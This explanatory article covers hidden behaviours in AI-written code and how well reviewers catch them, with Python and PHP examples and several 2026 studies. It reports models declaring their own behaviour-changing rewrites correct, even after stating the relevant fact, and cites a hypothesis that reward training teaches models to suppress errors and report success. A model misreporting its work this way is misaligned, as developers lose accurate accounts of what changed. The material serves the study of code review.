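# Hidden behaviours in AI-generated code and how well reviewers detect them

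## Three kinds of hidden behaviour and how detection is counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the project accepts it. The change usually arrives as a pull request, which shows the lines the author removed, the lines that replace them, a short description, and often the results of automated tests. The reviewer approves the pull request or sends it back with comments. Language models now write, rewrite, and review code.

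A hidden behaviour is something code does that its name, signature (the inputs it accepts), documentation and visible tests do not reveal. Human and model reviewers judge code by reading it, and a program's text can be a poor guide to what the program does. A hidden behaviour need not be intentional, or a mistake in any absolute sense. It does harm when it breaks the code's contract, which is whatever its callers (other code that uses it) are entitled to rely on. Part of the contract is documented, but the rest is unwritten habit, and programmers disagree about how much of that they are obliged to preserve.

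### One function and its rewrite

Suppose a shop has an old Python function that adds up a customer's basket. `items` is a list of prices in dollars, and `load_rate` looks up the exchange rate for a currency.

```python
def quote(items, currency):
    """Return the total price of the items."""
    rate = load_rate(currency)
    total = 0
    for price in sorted(items):
        total += price * rate
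    return int(total + 0.5)
```

The shop asks a model to modernise it and gets this back:

```python
_rate = None

def quote(items, currency):
    """Return the total price of the items."""
    global _rate
    if _rate is None:
        _rate = load_rate(currency)
    items.sort()
    total = 0
    for price in items:
        total += price * _rate
    return round(total)
```

The rewrite has the same name, inputs and one-line description as the original, and both versions pass a test that prices items at 10, 20 and 30 dollars and expects 60. But the rewrite differs in three ways, one for each kind of hidden behaviour: it drops a quirk, keeps module state and has a side effect.

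The quirk is in the last line. The old code adds a half and cuts off the fraction, so a total of 2.5 comes out as 3. `round` looks like the tidy spelling of the same operation, and a reviewer who sees a clumsy idiom give way to a built-in function will probably approve of it. But according to the Python documentation's *Built-in Functions*, `round` sends ties to the even neighbour, so 2.5 becomes 2. A total of 3.5 becomes 4 under either version. For ordinary positive totals, then, the two functions disagree only when the total ends in exactly one half and the whole number below it is even. (Refunds are messier: on a total of -2.7 the old code gives -2 and the new code -3.)

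Experience with other languages can mislead the reviewer here. In *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a 2018 thread on a mailing list for Python's developers, Bronson reported that 2.5 rounded to 3 in JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, C++, Java, Go and Rust. Python itself rounded halves away from zero until version 3. *r82051* (Dickinson, 2010), a late addition to that version's release notes, records the change. A reviewer can expose it by running both versions on a basket that comes to 2.5, such as `quote([1.5, 1.0], "USD")`, and comparing the answers. Programmers call this a differential test.

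The module state is the variable `_rate`. A module is a file of Python code, and according to the Python documentation, its top-level statements run only the first time a program imports it, so `_rate = None` runs once. The first call to `quote` stores a rate in `_rate`, and every later call reuses that rate, whatever currency the caller asked for. If a dollar is worth 150 yen and a ten-dollar item is quoted first in dollars and then in yen, both calls return 10, but the second should return 1500.

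Reviewers pass over this because it looks like a cache, a common and respectable way to avoid repeating a slow lookup. The line `if _rate is None` is exactly what a cache should contain. What the code lacks is any link between the stored rate and the currency it belongs to, and an absence is hard to spot. The reader also has to imagine two calls in a row while looking at the code for one. A test that quotes only in yen, in a freshly started program, passes. The exposing check is a pair of calls in the same running program, dollars and then yen, with the yen answer compared to the one a fresh start gives. (The same defect can make a whole test suite pass or fail according to the order in which its tests run.)

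The side effect comes from `items.sort()`. *Sorting Techniques*, a guide by Dalke and Hettinger in Python's documentation, explains that `sorted()` builds a new list, while the `sort()` method rearranges the existing one and returns `None`. The guide adds that the method is slightly more efficient if you don't need the original list, but nothing inside `quote` shows whether the caller does. `items` refers to the caller's list, although it looks like the function's own variable, so the list stays reordered after the call ends. If the web page prints the basket after computing the price, the customer sees the items in a different order.

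Readers easily miss this line because both versions sort, and sorting barely affects what the function returns (adding small prices first only limits the rounding error in floating-point sums). A reviewer can detect the change by copying the list before the call and comparing the copy with the original afterwards. The list has to start out unsorted, because sorting prices that are already in order, such as 10, 20 and 30, would leave them unchanged and the comparison would show no difference.

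A reviewer can find the stored rate and the reordered list by reading only the new code, but not the rounding change. `return round(total)` is normal Python, and a reviewer who never sees the old line cannot know that the function used to do something else. So a test of whether reviewers notice lost quirks has to show them the old code, or at least tell them what it did.

### Why old quirks acquire dependants

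The rounding change may not be a fault. The documentation specifies "the total price of the items" without mentioning rounding, so 2 fits it about as well as 3 does. Arguably, 2 is even better. Steven D'Aprano gave the standard argument later in the thread that Bronson started. If totals have one decimal digit and all digits are equally likely, most rounding errors cancel out. For example, rounding .1 down offsets rounding .9 up, but nothing offsets rounding .5 up. Always rounding .5 up therefore adds half a unit in every ten totals, an average upward error of 0.05 per total. Rounding half of the ties down removes this bias. By that reasoning, the old `quote` slightly overcharged customers and the model fixed it.

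Other people may have built things that depend on the old behaviour. For example, the shop's accounts department might have a script that recomputes every invoice by adding a half and truncating, and rejects any invoice that doesn't match. The script worked for ten years, but after the rewrite it starts rejecting a few invoices, and nothing in the pull request indicates why.

Software engineers know this as Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, who noticed while maintaining core libraries at Google that even very simple changes caused failures in far-off systems. According to the law, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, regardless of what is promised in the contract. *Software Engineering at Google* discusses the law at length, and its main example is the order in which a program goes through a hash table, a data structure with no guaranteed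 order. If you put five fruit names into a Python set and print them, they come out in a jumbled order. Experts advise against relying on that order, but people do, often without knowing. For example, a library may put the values into a message to another computer, where a program comes to depend on the order in which they arrive. Some languages now shuffle the order deliberately to prevent this, but the book reports that some code uses the shuffling as a crude random-number generator and would break if the order stopped being random.

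Python's rounding similarly surprised programmers but became part of the language's contract through use. D'Aprano defended round-to-even on its merits, but he also argued that even if it had been a mistake, it could no longer simply be removed, because Python 3 had used it for about a decade and people relied on it. Reversing it would take one release with a silent warning, another with a visible one, and only then a new default.

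Not every quirk has to be preserved. Google's engineers plan around the law, knowing they can't abolish it, and weigh the value of each change against the work of finding and repairing what it breaks. The shop might well decide to keep `round` and fix the accounts script, but it can only make that decision if somebody notices the change, which is the reviewer's job.

### AIRA and code that fails quietly

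Human programmers also drop quirks, misuse caches and sort lists that other code uses, but Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI-generated code is more prone to one kind of hidden behaviour. He says it "fails quietly", meaning that when something goes wrong inside, the program carries on and reports success. In his example, a function tries to save some data, catches the error when saving fails, logs it, and returns the status "ok". The equivalent in `quote` would be a rewrite that catches a failed rate lookup and uses a rate of 1 instead, so that a customer paying in yen gets the dollar figure and no error appears anywhere.

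Parris suggests a cause in his Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their output. Raters give low marks to programs that crash, but often not to programs that return plausible wrong results. He proposes that over many rounds of training, models learn to suppress errors. This is a reasonable conjecture, but his studies don't test it. He lists the obvious experiment, comparing models before and after training on human feedback, as future work.

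He does measure how often a scanner flags code. AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) consists of 15 checks. The scanner applies 13 of them by fixed rules, without running the code, and the other two need a human. The strongest of his three studies compares 955 files from pull requests by AI coding agents with 955 files from human authors. He matched the two groups on language and file size and allowed at most four files from any one project. The AI files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files 231, or 0.435 against 0.242 per file, a ratio of 1.80. The AI files had more findings in all three languages, with ratios of 1.86 in JavaScript, 2.27 in Python and 1.42 in TypeScript. Most of the support for this difference comes from the check for swallowed errors, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files did worse on the check for unsupervised background tasks,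 with 96 failures against 80, and the two groups were about level on several other checks.

The ratio of 1.80 is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Parris gives no significance test, and the findings cluster. In his earlier pilot, with 300 files on each side, a single human-written TypeScript file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group and reversed the result for that language. The pilot also found no difference in Python, which showed the largest ratio in the later, bigger study. As Parris acknowledges, the matching doesn't account for what the code is for, and a web application plausibly needs more error-catching than a mathematics library, whoever writes it. Undeclared AI help in the "human" files would instead shrink the gap. Most seriously, nobody checked by hand whether the findings were real faults. Parris says some flagged patterns are harmless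 in context, and if those are more common in one group than the other, the ratio is misleading.

The study is also only loosely relevant to the shop's function. None of AIRA's checks targets rounding, stored state like that in `_rate`, or altered arguments, so a clean scan of `quote` would be no evidence that any of them is absent.

In a smaller comparison in the same work, Parris used both the scanner and a language model to run the same checks on three single files. The scanner recorded 22 failures. The model also recorded 5 of these as failures but passed the other 17. Parris concludes that the model suppresses failures when it reviews code, just as he believes models do when they write it. He may be right, but the comparison includes no independent evidence of which verdicts were correct, and the counts would be the same if the scanner had raised 17 false alarms.

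### Oracles, planted defects and the two rates

An oracle can settle such a disagreement. It is an independent check that determines whether a behaviour is present, and the tester scores the reviewer against it. The three exposing checks can serve as the oracle for `quote` because they run the code and don't depend on anyone's reading of it.

An oracle's expected answers can easily come from the wrong source. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 records, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish who writes a test from where its expected answer comes from. A model may invent the inputs while the old program supplies the outputs, which works well for catching lost quirks. But if the model runs its own rewrite on 2.5, sees 2, and records 2 as the correct answer, the test will pass whether or not the old program returned 2. Liang, Gan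 and colleagues also warn more generally that passing tests does not establish that two programs behave alike.

Oracles can also miss changes in behaviour. Suppose the tester looks for the rounding change by running the old and new code on random single prices, in dollars and whole cents. One price in 100 ends in .50, and half of those have an even number of dollars, so about one price in 200 exposes the difference. A run of 100 random prices therefore has a roughly 61% chance (0.995^100) of missing it. The tester would then record the rewrite as clean and count a reviewer's correct warning about rounding as a mistake.

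Planting the defect avoids most of this. A planted defect is a fault that the tester puts into code on purpose, so the tester knows what a reviewer should find. The tester might take the legacy `quote`, add the line `items.sort()` just before the loop, change nothing else, and confirm the side effect with the list-copy check. The original and the altered copy are then controlled variants, which are versions of one test item that differ in a single chosen respect. If a reviewer objects to the altered copy and accepts the original, only the sort or chance can explain the difference. The variants can also differ in something outside the code, such as the instructions given to two reviewers of the same file.

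The clean twin needs checking too. If a tester plants another defect in the model's rewrite and forgets that the rewrite already rounds differently, the "clean" twin will contain the rounding difference as a hidden behaviour.

To illustrate how detection is counted, suppose a tester prepares 40 versions of `quote`, 20 with a planted hidden behaviour and 20 without, and a reviewer reads them all.

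| | Hidden behaviour present | Hidden behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports it | 12 (hits) | 3 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer does not report it | 8 (misses) | 17 (correct passes) |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of items with a hidden behaviour in which the reviewer reports that behaviour. It is the number of hits divided by the total of hits and misses, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that the reviewer wrongly flags. It is the number of false alarms divided by the total of false alarms and correct passes, here 3 out of 20, or 15%. Each rate uses only one column of the table.

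A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. A reviewer who flags all 40 versions without opening them catches all 20 defective ones, a detection rate of 100%. The same reviewer has a false alarm rate of 100%, but a tester who prepared only defective versions could not measure it. A reviewer who flips a coin for each file gets about 50% on both. Blind flagging generally produces equal rates, so the evidence that a reviewer can tell the files apart is the gap between the two rates, which is 45 percentage points in the example.

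A careful tester counts a hit only when the reviewer names the hidden behaviour, so a complaint about variable names doesn't count if the file secretly reorders the caller's list. This requirement makes the blind strategy harder but doesn't rule it out. A reviewer could paste the same three sentences under every pull request, warning that rounding may have changed, that state may persist between calls and that arguments may be altered. Every planted defect in the set of 40 files would count as found, but the 20 clean files would get the same warnings. In ordinary work, where hidden behaviours may be much rarer than one file in two, an even smaller share of those warnings would be right.

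## Integer division in Python 2: models reviewing their own rewrites

Python's division operator, `/`, treats integers differently in versions 2 and 3. In Python 2, `5/2` is 2, because dividing one integer by another rounds the answer down. In Python 3 it is 2.5. Even when the division is exact, the type of the result changes, so `4/2` is the integer 2 in Python 2 and the float 2.0 in Python 3. Code that divides integers can therefore run without errors after a move to Python 3 but give different answers, which makes it a good test of whether a model notices that its rewrite has lost a quirk of the original.

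Zadka and van Rossum (2001), in *PEP 238*, called Python's old division rule a design bug because the same expression rounds down for integers but not for floating-point numbers, so its result depends on what callers pass. They argued for changing the rule even though this would break existing code, because there was a finite amount of old code to repair but no limit to the future code the bug could affect. Python 2 kept the old rule by default, but added a new operator, `//`, that always rounds down, and optional warnings when a program divided integers the old way.

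Suppose an old Python 2 function divides boxes among shops with the line `return a / b`. A model that rewrites it for Python 3 has three obvious choices, and none matches the original behaviour on every input.

| Inputs | Python 2: `a / b` | Python 3: `a / b` | Python 3: `a // b` | Python 3: `int(a / b)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| -5 and 2 | -3 | -2.5 | -3 | -2 |
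| 5.0 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The `//` operator is correct as long as callers pass only integers. `int(a / b)` looks equivalent, but it gives wrong results for negative numbers because it rounds towards zero, and for very large ones because `/` keeps only about 53 bits of precision. The function's code doesn't show which inputs it receives, so `fixdiv.py`, one of the conversion scripts that Zadka and van Rossum announced, based its patches on what happened when the program ran.

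### Sixty snippets and eleven models

*Articulate but Wrong* (May 2026) tested whether models preserve such behaviour and can tell when they haven't. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services but did the study independently of the company. They assembled 60 short pieces of Python 2 code in three groups of 20, and each piece came with a statement of what it does under Python 2. Semantic traps are code whose meaning changes in Python 3, as with division. Syntactic traps use old syntax that Python 3 rejects, such as `print "hello"` without brackets. Benign controls need no real modernisation.

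Eleven models from seven families rewrote every snippet under three phrasings of the request, producing 1,980 rewrites, 660 in each group. An oracle compared each rewrite's behaviour with the Python 2 behaviour, and counted a difference in type as a change even when the values were equal. Because the expected answers came from Python 2 rather than the models, this method avoids the problem Liang and colleagues described, where a rewrite is used as its own standard of correctness. Each model then judged, yes or no, whether its own rewrite preserved the original's behaviour.

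| Group | Rewrites | Behaviour changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic traps | 660 | 262 | 39.7% |
| Syntactic traps | 660 | about 84 | 12.7% |
| Benign controls | 660 | about 46 | 7.0% |

The controls are what give the first row its meaning. Models sometimes break code that they had no reason to touch, and an oracle sometimes gets a verdict wrong. Both kinds of error would show up in the benign group as well, so the 32.7 points between the top and bottom rows are a better measure of what the traps add than the 39.7% alone. (The controls still pass through a model, unlike the untouched files that serve as the baseline in a later experiment on old WordPress code.)

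The low rate for syntactic traps is not surprising, because the old syntax causes an error in Python 3, which shows that the line needs changing. A division sign is valid in both versions, so it causes no such error.

Nearly every model failed on a small group of numeric snippets under every phrasing. The models also tended to fail on the same snippets, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs. More expensive or more capable models did not reliably fail less often. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from the task, not the scale of the model. That seems reasonable for the few numeric snippets, though several of the eleven models were already old when the researchers tested them.

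### How the comparison and the parser moved the rates

Python treats `2 == 2.0` as true, so a tester who compares outputs with ordinary equality will accept a rewrite that turns 2 into 2.0. Under that comparison, the rate for semantic traps falls from 39.7% (262 changes) to about 26.7% (roughly 176), so about a third of the reported changes affect only the type.

Whether those should count depends on the contract. A caller that adds the result to another number is unaffected. But a caller that prints it will show the shop "2.0 boxes", and one that uses it as a position in a list will crash, because Python accepts only integers there. Zadka and van Rossum hoped for a language in which 1 and 1.0 behave alike everywhere, and on that view the strict oracle counts too much. Hyrum's law supports the strict count, since callers can observe a type. The strict count seems right for a library with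 unknown callers, but it may exaggerate the damage by half for a script with one known caller. The researchers were right to treat the choice as part of the experiment's design.

The other choice is how the tester extracts the code from a model's reply, which may surround the program with explanation and formatting marks. With a naive parser, the measured rate of behaviour changes in benign controls rises from 7.0% to about 23%. The parser alone accounts for that increase, which amounts to roughly a hundred additional "behaviour changes" in code that needed no modernising. The controls would then have looked worse than the syntactic traps do in the table above.

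This kind of error occurs in more than one study. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a draft failed its tests and the reviewed version passed because the reviewer removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program. The paper counts this as a successful review.

### One change in three endorsed

When models reviewed their own rewrites, they endorsed 83 of the 262 semantic changes. If an endorsement counts as a miss, self-review missed 31.7% of the changes and detected 68.3%.

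Several models correctly described the difference between Python 2 and Python 3 that had broken their rewrite, then declared the behaviour preserved. The study takes its title from endorsements like these. In an invented example, a model explains that Python 2 rounds integer division down and Python 3 doesn't, then concludes that the new function returns the same results. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain the misses, because these models stated the relevant fact but failed to apply it to the code. A person who skims such an answer for signs that the model considered division will find them, and may trust the verdict more than a bare "yes".

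On average, the models endorsed one in three of their own semantic changes, but few models were close to that rate. Five of the eleven never endorsed one, and the other six made all 83 endorsements. One of those six, a widely deployed model, endorsed every semantic change it had made.

Some of the 83 endorsements may also reflect disagreement about what the rewrites had to preserve. Roughly 86 of the semantic changes affected only the result's type, such as returning 2.0 instead of 2, and Python's `==` treats those values as equal. The headline figures don't show how many of these type-only changes were endorsed. They are unlikely to account for nearly all the endorsements, but the totals alone don't rule that out. A miss rate calculated using ordinary equality would be useful.

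### A miss rate without a false alarm rate

The bigger problem is that neither the four headline findings nor the conclusion includes the rate at which self-review rejected rewrites that did preserve behaviour. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the five models with no misses read carefully or answered "no" to nearly everything.

There is good evidence that models reviewing code often reject correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met a written requirement, using a correct and a buggy version for each task. On the HumanEval set of short Python problems, GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the buggy programs under the plainest prompt but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When also asked for an explanation, it accepted no buggy programs and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. Because it accepted no buggy programs, it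 would get a perfect score if its results were reported the way *Articulate but Wrong* reports them. The other four models rejected between 25.6% and 57.3% of the correct programs under the plain prompt.

Other models lean the opposite way. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two programs, both written by people for programming contests, do the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost every pair equivalent, so it was right on 98% of the equivalent pairs within one language but only 4% to 7% of the non-equivalent pairs. A model with this bias would approve nearly all of its own broken rewrites, regardless of whether they involved division or who wrote the code. The one model in *Articulate but Wrong* with a 100% miss rate may have the same bias.

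The 26% false alarm rate that Jin and Chen found would matter a great deal in practice. By subtraction, about 1,588 of the 1,980 rewrites preserved behaviour. A self-reviewer that wrongly rejected 26% of them would raise about 410 false alarms, more than the number of rewrites that changed behaviour (about 392). Even if it also caught every real change, more than half of its rejections would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from a different task. The true rate can probably be calculated, since the researchers ran self-review on 1,979 of the 1,980 rewrites, including correct ones, and published the raw logs.

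### Twenty snippets behind 660 rewrites

Each row of 660 rewrites comes from only 20 snippets, each rewritten 33 times (eleven models, three phrasings). Repeated attempts at one snippet are not independent, particularly when the same snippets are hard for different models. If eight snippets always failed and twelve never did, the failure rate would be 40%, almost exactly the reported figure.

The margin of error on the 39.7% failure rate is about 4 percentage points either way if the 660 attempts are independent, and about 21 points if they are equivalent to only 20 independent attempts. The attempts are correlated but not identical, so the true margin is somewhere between. The gap between semantic traps and benign controls would probably hold even with 20 independent attempts, because a split of 8 failures in 20 against 1 in 20 would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. The exact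 failure rate is much less certain.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) withdrew one of its own findings about planted defects in AI code review after correcting for this kind of clustering.

The figures for individual models are weaker still. An average model had about 24 semantic changes to judge, at most three from any one snippet, so a miss rate of 0% or 100% may reflect its answers on eight or ten snippets. The reported rates of behaviour change by model are also inconsistent. They range from 5.6% to 46.7% in the paper's text, but from 15.0% to 65.0% in its table of results by model. Each model made 60 attempts at semantic traps and 180 attempts overall, and 5.6% matches 10 failures out of 180 but no whole number out of 60. The lower range may therefore cover all three groups and the higher one only the semantic traps, but this is a guess, and the difference matters when comparing models.

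A larger sample of snippets would help more than additional models or phrasings. The whole experiment cost about $3.40 in model fees, so most of the work is in writing good snippets and checking what they did under Python 2. Even with a larger sample, 39.7% would not be an estimate for legacy code in general, because the researchers chose snippets that contain traps. They expect the pattern to carry over to real projects, but not the rates.

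### Would another model do better?

The researchers tested only self-review and left review by several models, or by a model with tools, as open questions. If a model is blind to its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have a different model review the rewrite. Where the review is requested may matter as well as who does it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate a code patch more favourably in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh one, while merely naming the author has little effect.

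*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two kinds of reviewer on 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Ten items were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Fresh sessions of the same model scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of reported problems that match a planted error. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions, scored 32.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the code items alone, the same model scored higher than GPT-5.4 (40.7% versus 29.8%), but Song did not test that difference for significance.

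Combining reviewers looked more promising. One review by each model together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by the same model. But on the 145 errors that allow the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, 76 against 82. The gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

Two models that find different errors do not necessarily have different blind spots. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports that when two model families reviewed the same change, each found problems that the other missed. The paper warns against attributing this to the family, because it did not check how much one family's findings vary from run to run. Song did check, and found that two fresh reviews by the same model shared only 52% of the errors that either of them found. The figure was 46% when GPT-5.4 did one of the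 two reviews instead, so most of the disagreement appears without changing the model.

Song's data have problems that could bias the comparison. He has no raw output for the same-model reviews. In the first run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, while the automatic scorer searched for Korean keywords, so it may have scored the same model too low.

Xiang and colleagues measured something closer to what a programmer cares about, namely whether the code is correct after the review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets without running anything and returned a final program. Hidden tests served as the oracle. Their counts of repaired and broken drafts can be set against the number of drafts that failed or passed to begin with:

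| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Self-review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 12.9 percentage points and left Claude's unchanged. Review by the other model raised GPT-5.5's by 18.1 points and lowered Claude's by 8.6. Claude's rate fell because, as the last column shows, GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's failing drafts than Claude did and broke 13 that worked. The prompt probably made this worse by requiring the reviewer to return a complete program each time instead of letting it simply approve or object. Still, review by a different model can clearly do harm, and a test that used only failing drafts would have missed this.

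Neither experiment required the reviewer to notice that a rewrite had lost an old quirk. *Articulate but Wrong* gives some reason to doubt that models would notice, since a model that makes the same division mistake may not recognise it in another model's work. But it might still spot the mistake when reviewing, and the only way to find out is to have every model judge every other model's rewrites.

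*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, used a suitable design. Its researchers gave each model wrong answers from itself and the other models, without revealing which model had produced them. They then estimated how much more often a model accepted its own errors, after adjusting for how often it accepted answers in general. Under the same design, the eleven models would each review all 660 semantic rewrites, including the correct ones. These 7,260 reviews would cost about six dollars at the original experiment's average price per call.

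## Old WordPress files: rewritten code compared with code left alone

A developer can leave an old file alone if it still works. The Python 2 experiment did not have this option as a comparison. Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) made it their main comparison in *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*.

The researchers took 100 files from WordPress 4.0, a 2014 release of the website software, and asked five models to update each one to the standards of PHP 8.3, a version of the language WordPress is written in. Each model saw one complete file at a time and nothing else from the project. It couldn't run anything, and the researchers kept its first complete answer. The prompt also told the model to preserve inputs, outputs, side effects and compatibility with callers, so a model that dropped a quirk of the original code was disobeying an explicit instruction.

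### 630 checks and two baselines

The oracle was a set of 630 automated checks that the models never saw. For each file, one researcher chose functions that outside code can call, picked inputs for them, and worked out the correct outputs and side effects from WordPress's documentation and the original code. The researcher did this before looking at any rewritten file. A second researcher, who had no access to the rewrites, reviewed the checks. The order matters because someone who has already read a rewrite may aim the checks at faults they noticed, or accept a changed answer as the right one.

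Of the 630 checks, 109 test only that a file loads and runs without crashing, and 441 compare outputs or stored data. The other 80 depend on implementation details, so a harmless change could make them fail, but leaving them out improves each model's result by only one to three files.

Mahmud and colleagues ran the same checks on the untouched files. Without that baseline, every fault in the test set-up would count against the model. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a study of models that rework code for readability, the original code failed some of its own tests, apparently because the researchers' set-up had broken the tests.

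The other baseline was Rector, a tool that upgrades PHP using fixed rules. According to Rector's documentation, it parses a file and changes code that matches a rule, and each rule makes only one kind of change. Like the models, it worked on one file at a time and didn't run the code. Its results therefore indicate how much breakage is unavoidable under those conditions.

| | Files passing every check | Working files broken (of 83) | Failing files fixed (of 17) | Outdated patterns removed |
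|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched originals | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 | not scored |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 | 30.5% |

Every model left fewer working files than it started with. The smallest loss was Claude's, at 24 files (95% interval 12 to 35), so chance is a poor explanation. The researchers compared whole files rather than individual checks because a single fatal error fails every check in a file, so the checks are not independent. This avoids most of the clustering problem in the Python 2 results.

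Rewrites by four of the models passed between 58 and 68 of the 99 checks that the original files failed, and Rector's passed 62. But the models' rewrites failed between 122 and 215 of the 531 checks that the originals passed, while Rector's failed 12.

The researchers used Rector to select the files, favouring those with many patterns that its rules recognise. This may have helped Rector's repairs, but it can't explain why the models broke files that worked. Rector also broke seven working files, although its website calls it "100 % reliable" because it looks for narrowly defined patterns.

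### Changes that PHP 8.3 did not require

Rector's rules found 511 outdated patterns in the 100 files. Mahmud and colleagues classed 37 of them as required changes, because the old code fails or behaves differently under PHP 8.3. Another 85 only trigger warnings, and the remaining 389 are optional changes, such as replacing an older way of writing arrays.

Only 26 of the 100 files required a change. Of the other 74, 73 passed every check when left alone. The models broke between 26 and 44 of those 73 files (36% to 60%), while Rector broke 6 (8%).

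Optional edits were no riskier than required ones. Ten of the 26 files with a required change already worked, and the models broke five to seven of those ten, which is at least as high a rate. But four of the models also fixed six to nine of the 26 files, so they came out roughly even there, while the other 74 files included only one failing file to fix. By that arithmetic, a developer who sent a model only the 26 files would have ended up near the original 83 working files. The researchers didn't test whether telling the model to make only required changes would also help.

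Heavily edited files were not much more likely to break than lightly edited ones. Among files that worked before editing, 50% of the half with larger edits broke, compared with 43% of the half with smaller edits. Reviewers therefore have little reason to check short changes less carefully.

### An error object becomes an exception

One of the broken files contains a method that reads a diff, a text listing the differences between two files. The caller can specify the diff's format. If the format is one the method doesn't support, the old code returns an error object, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's version throws an exception. Mahmud and colleagues don't name the class, but the description fits `Text_Diff_Engine_string`, which Persson wrote in 2005 and WordPress still includes. In simplified form, the change is:

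```php
// original
return PEAR::raiseError('Type of diff is unsupported');

// rewrite
throw new InvalidArgumentException('Type of diff is unsupported');
```

PEAR is an old collection of PHP libraries with its own convention for reporting errors. A function returns either its normal result or an error object, and the caller checks which it got. *PEAR Errors (2)*, a slide from PHP's archive of talks, demonstrates the convention, and a caller of this method would look much the same:

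```php
$result = $engine->diff($text, $mode);
if (PEAR::isError($result)) {
    echo $result->getMessage();
}
```

With the old method, an unsupported format produces a message and the program continues. With the new one, the exception leaves `diff` before `$result` receives a value, so the `if` line never runs. The program then stops unless surrounding code catches the exception.

The documentation wouldn't have helped, because neither the comment above Persson's method nor the published reference, PEAR's *Text_Diff_Engine_string* (2019), mentions an error object. Both say that the method returns an array. The comment may even have encouraged the change, since a method that declares an array return type can't return an error object, and modern PHP code usually throws an exception instead.

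A reviewer who compares the two versions can see that `return` has become `throw`. To recognise this as a regression, the reviewer has to know what the callers do, and their code is in other files. The change looks like an improvement, and might be one in a new program. The rewritten method passed three of its four checks, so a quick trial with a valid diff would probably not have revealed the regression.

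### Most regressions were much louder

The error object is a good example of a hidden behaviour but not a typical regression. For each model, between 66% and 81% of the regressed checks were in files that failed to load or crashed on a path that the checks tested.

Many of these failures came from type declarations, which state what kind of value a function accepts or returns. PHP's `__set()` method runs when code assigns a value to a property that it can't otherwise reach. If the method declares a return type, PHP 8 allows only `void` (no value). Claude declared `mixed` (any value), so the file failed to load and all nine of its checks failed. In another file, Claude added a return type to a method but not to a subclass's version of it, which PHP also rejects.

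A reader could easily miss either mistake, because `mixed` is a valid type and the declaration makes the code look more careful. But loading the file exposes either one immediately, even to someone who knows nothing about WordPress. PHP's syntax check, which doesn't run the program, also catches some of these errors. When the researchers restored the original wherever a rewrite failed that check, this recovered between 8 and 15 files per model. The best result rose to 69, which is 14 below the result for leaving every file alone.

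Counting failed checks exaggerates the share of obvious failures, because a file that doesn't load fails all its checks. Of the files in which a model caused any regression, 29% to 51% failed to load. The less obvious failures included a function that returned the integer 123 where the original returned the string '123', similar to the type changes in the Python 2 study. Some rewrites also made public properties private, which is harmless until code in another file tries to read one.

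This study measures how often a rewrite contained something for a reviewer to find. It provides no detection rate because no human or model reviewers took part.

### A newer agent that can run its code

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and each had one attempt per file. Today's coding agents can read a whole project, run the code they write and correct it, which should prevent most of the load failures. It is less clear whether this would also preserve the old files' quirks.

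In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.6 model, move twelve features of a shopping mall management program from Visual Basic 6 to C#. Claude Code could compile and run its work. One of the researchers, who maintains the old program, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the original code. He looked for the rules in the new code and compared what the two versions stored in the database. Equivalence was 70% overall, ranging from 92% for simple features to 47% for the two most complex.

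These percentages can't be compared with the WordPress file counts, and two features is a very small sample. They still suggest that running the new code isn't enough to check a rewrite of complicated software. The agent could read the old program's source code, but the researchers don't describe giving it a working copy to compare against. Without one, an agent that runs its new program can find out that it crashes, but not that a rule is missing.

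### Rules that the code implies

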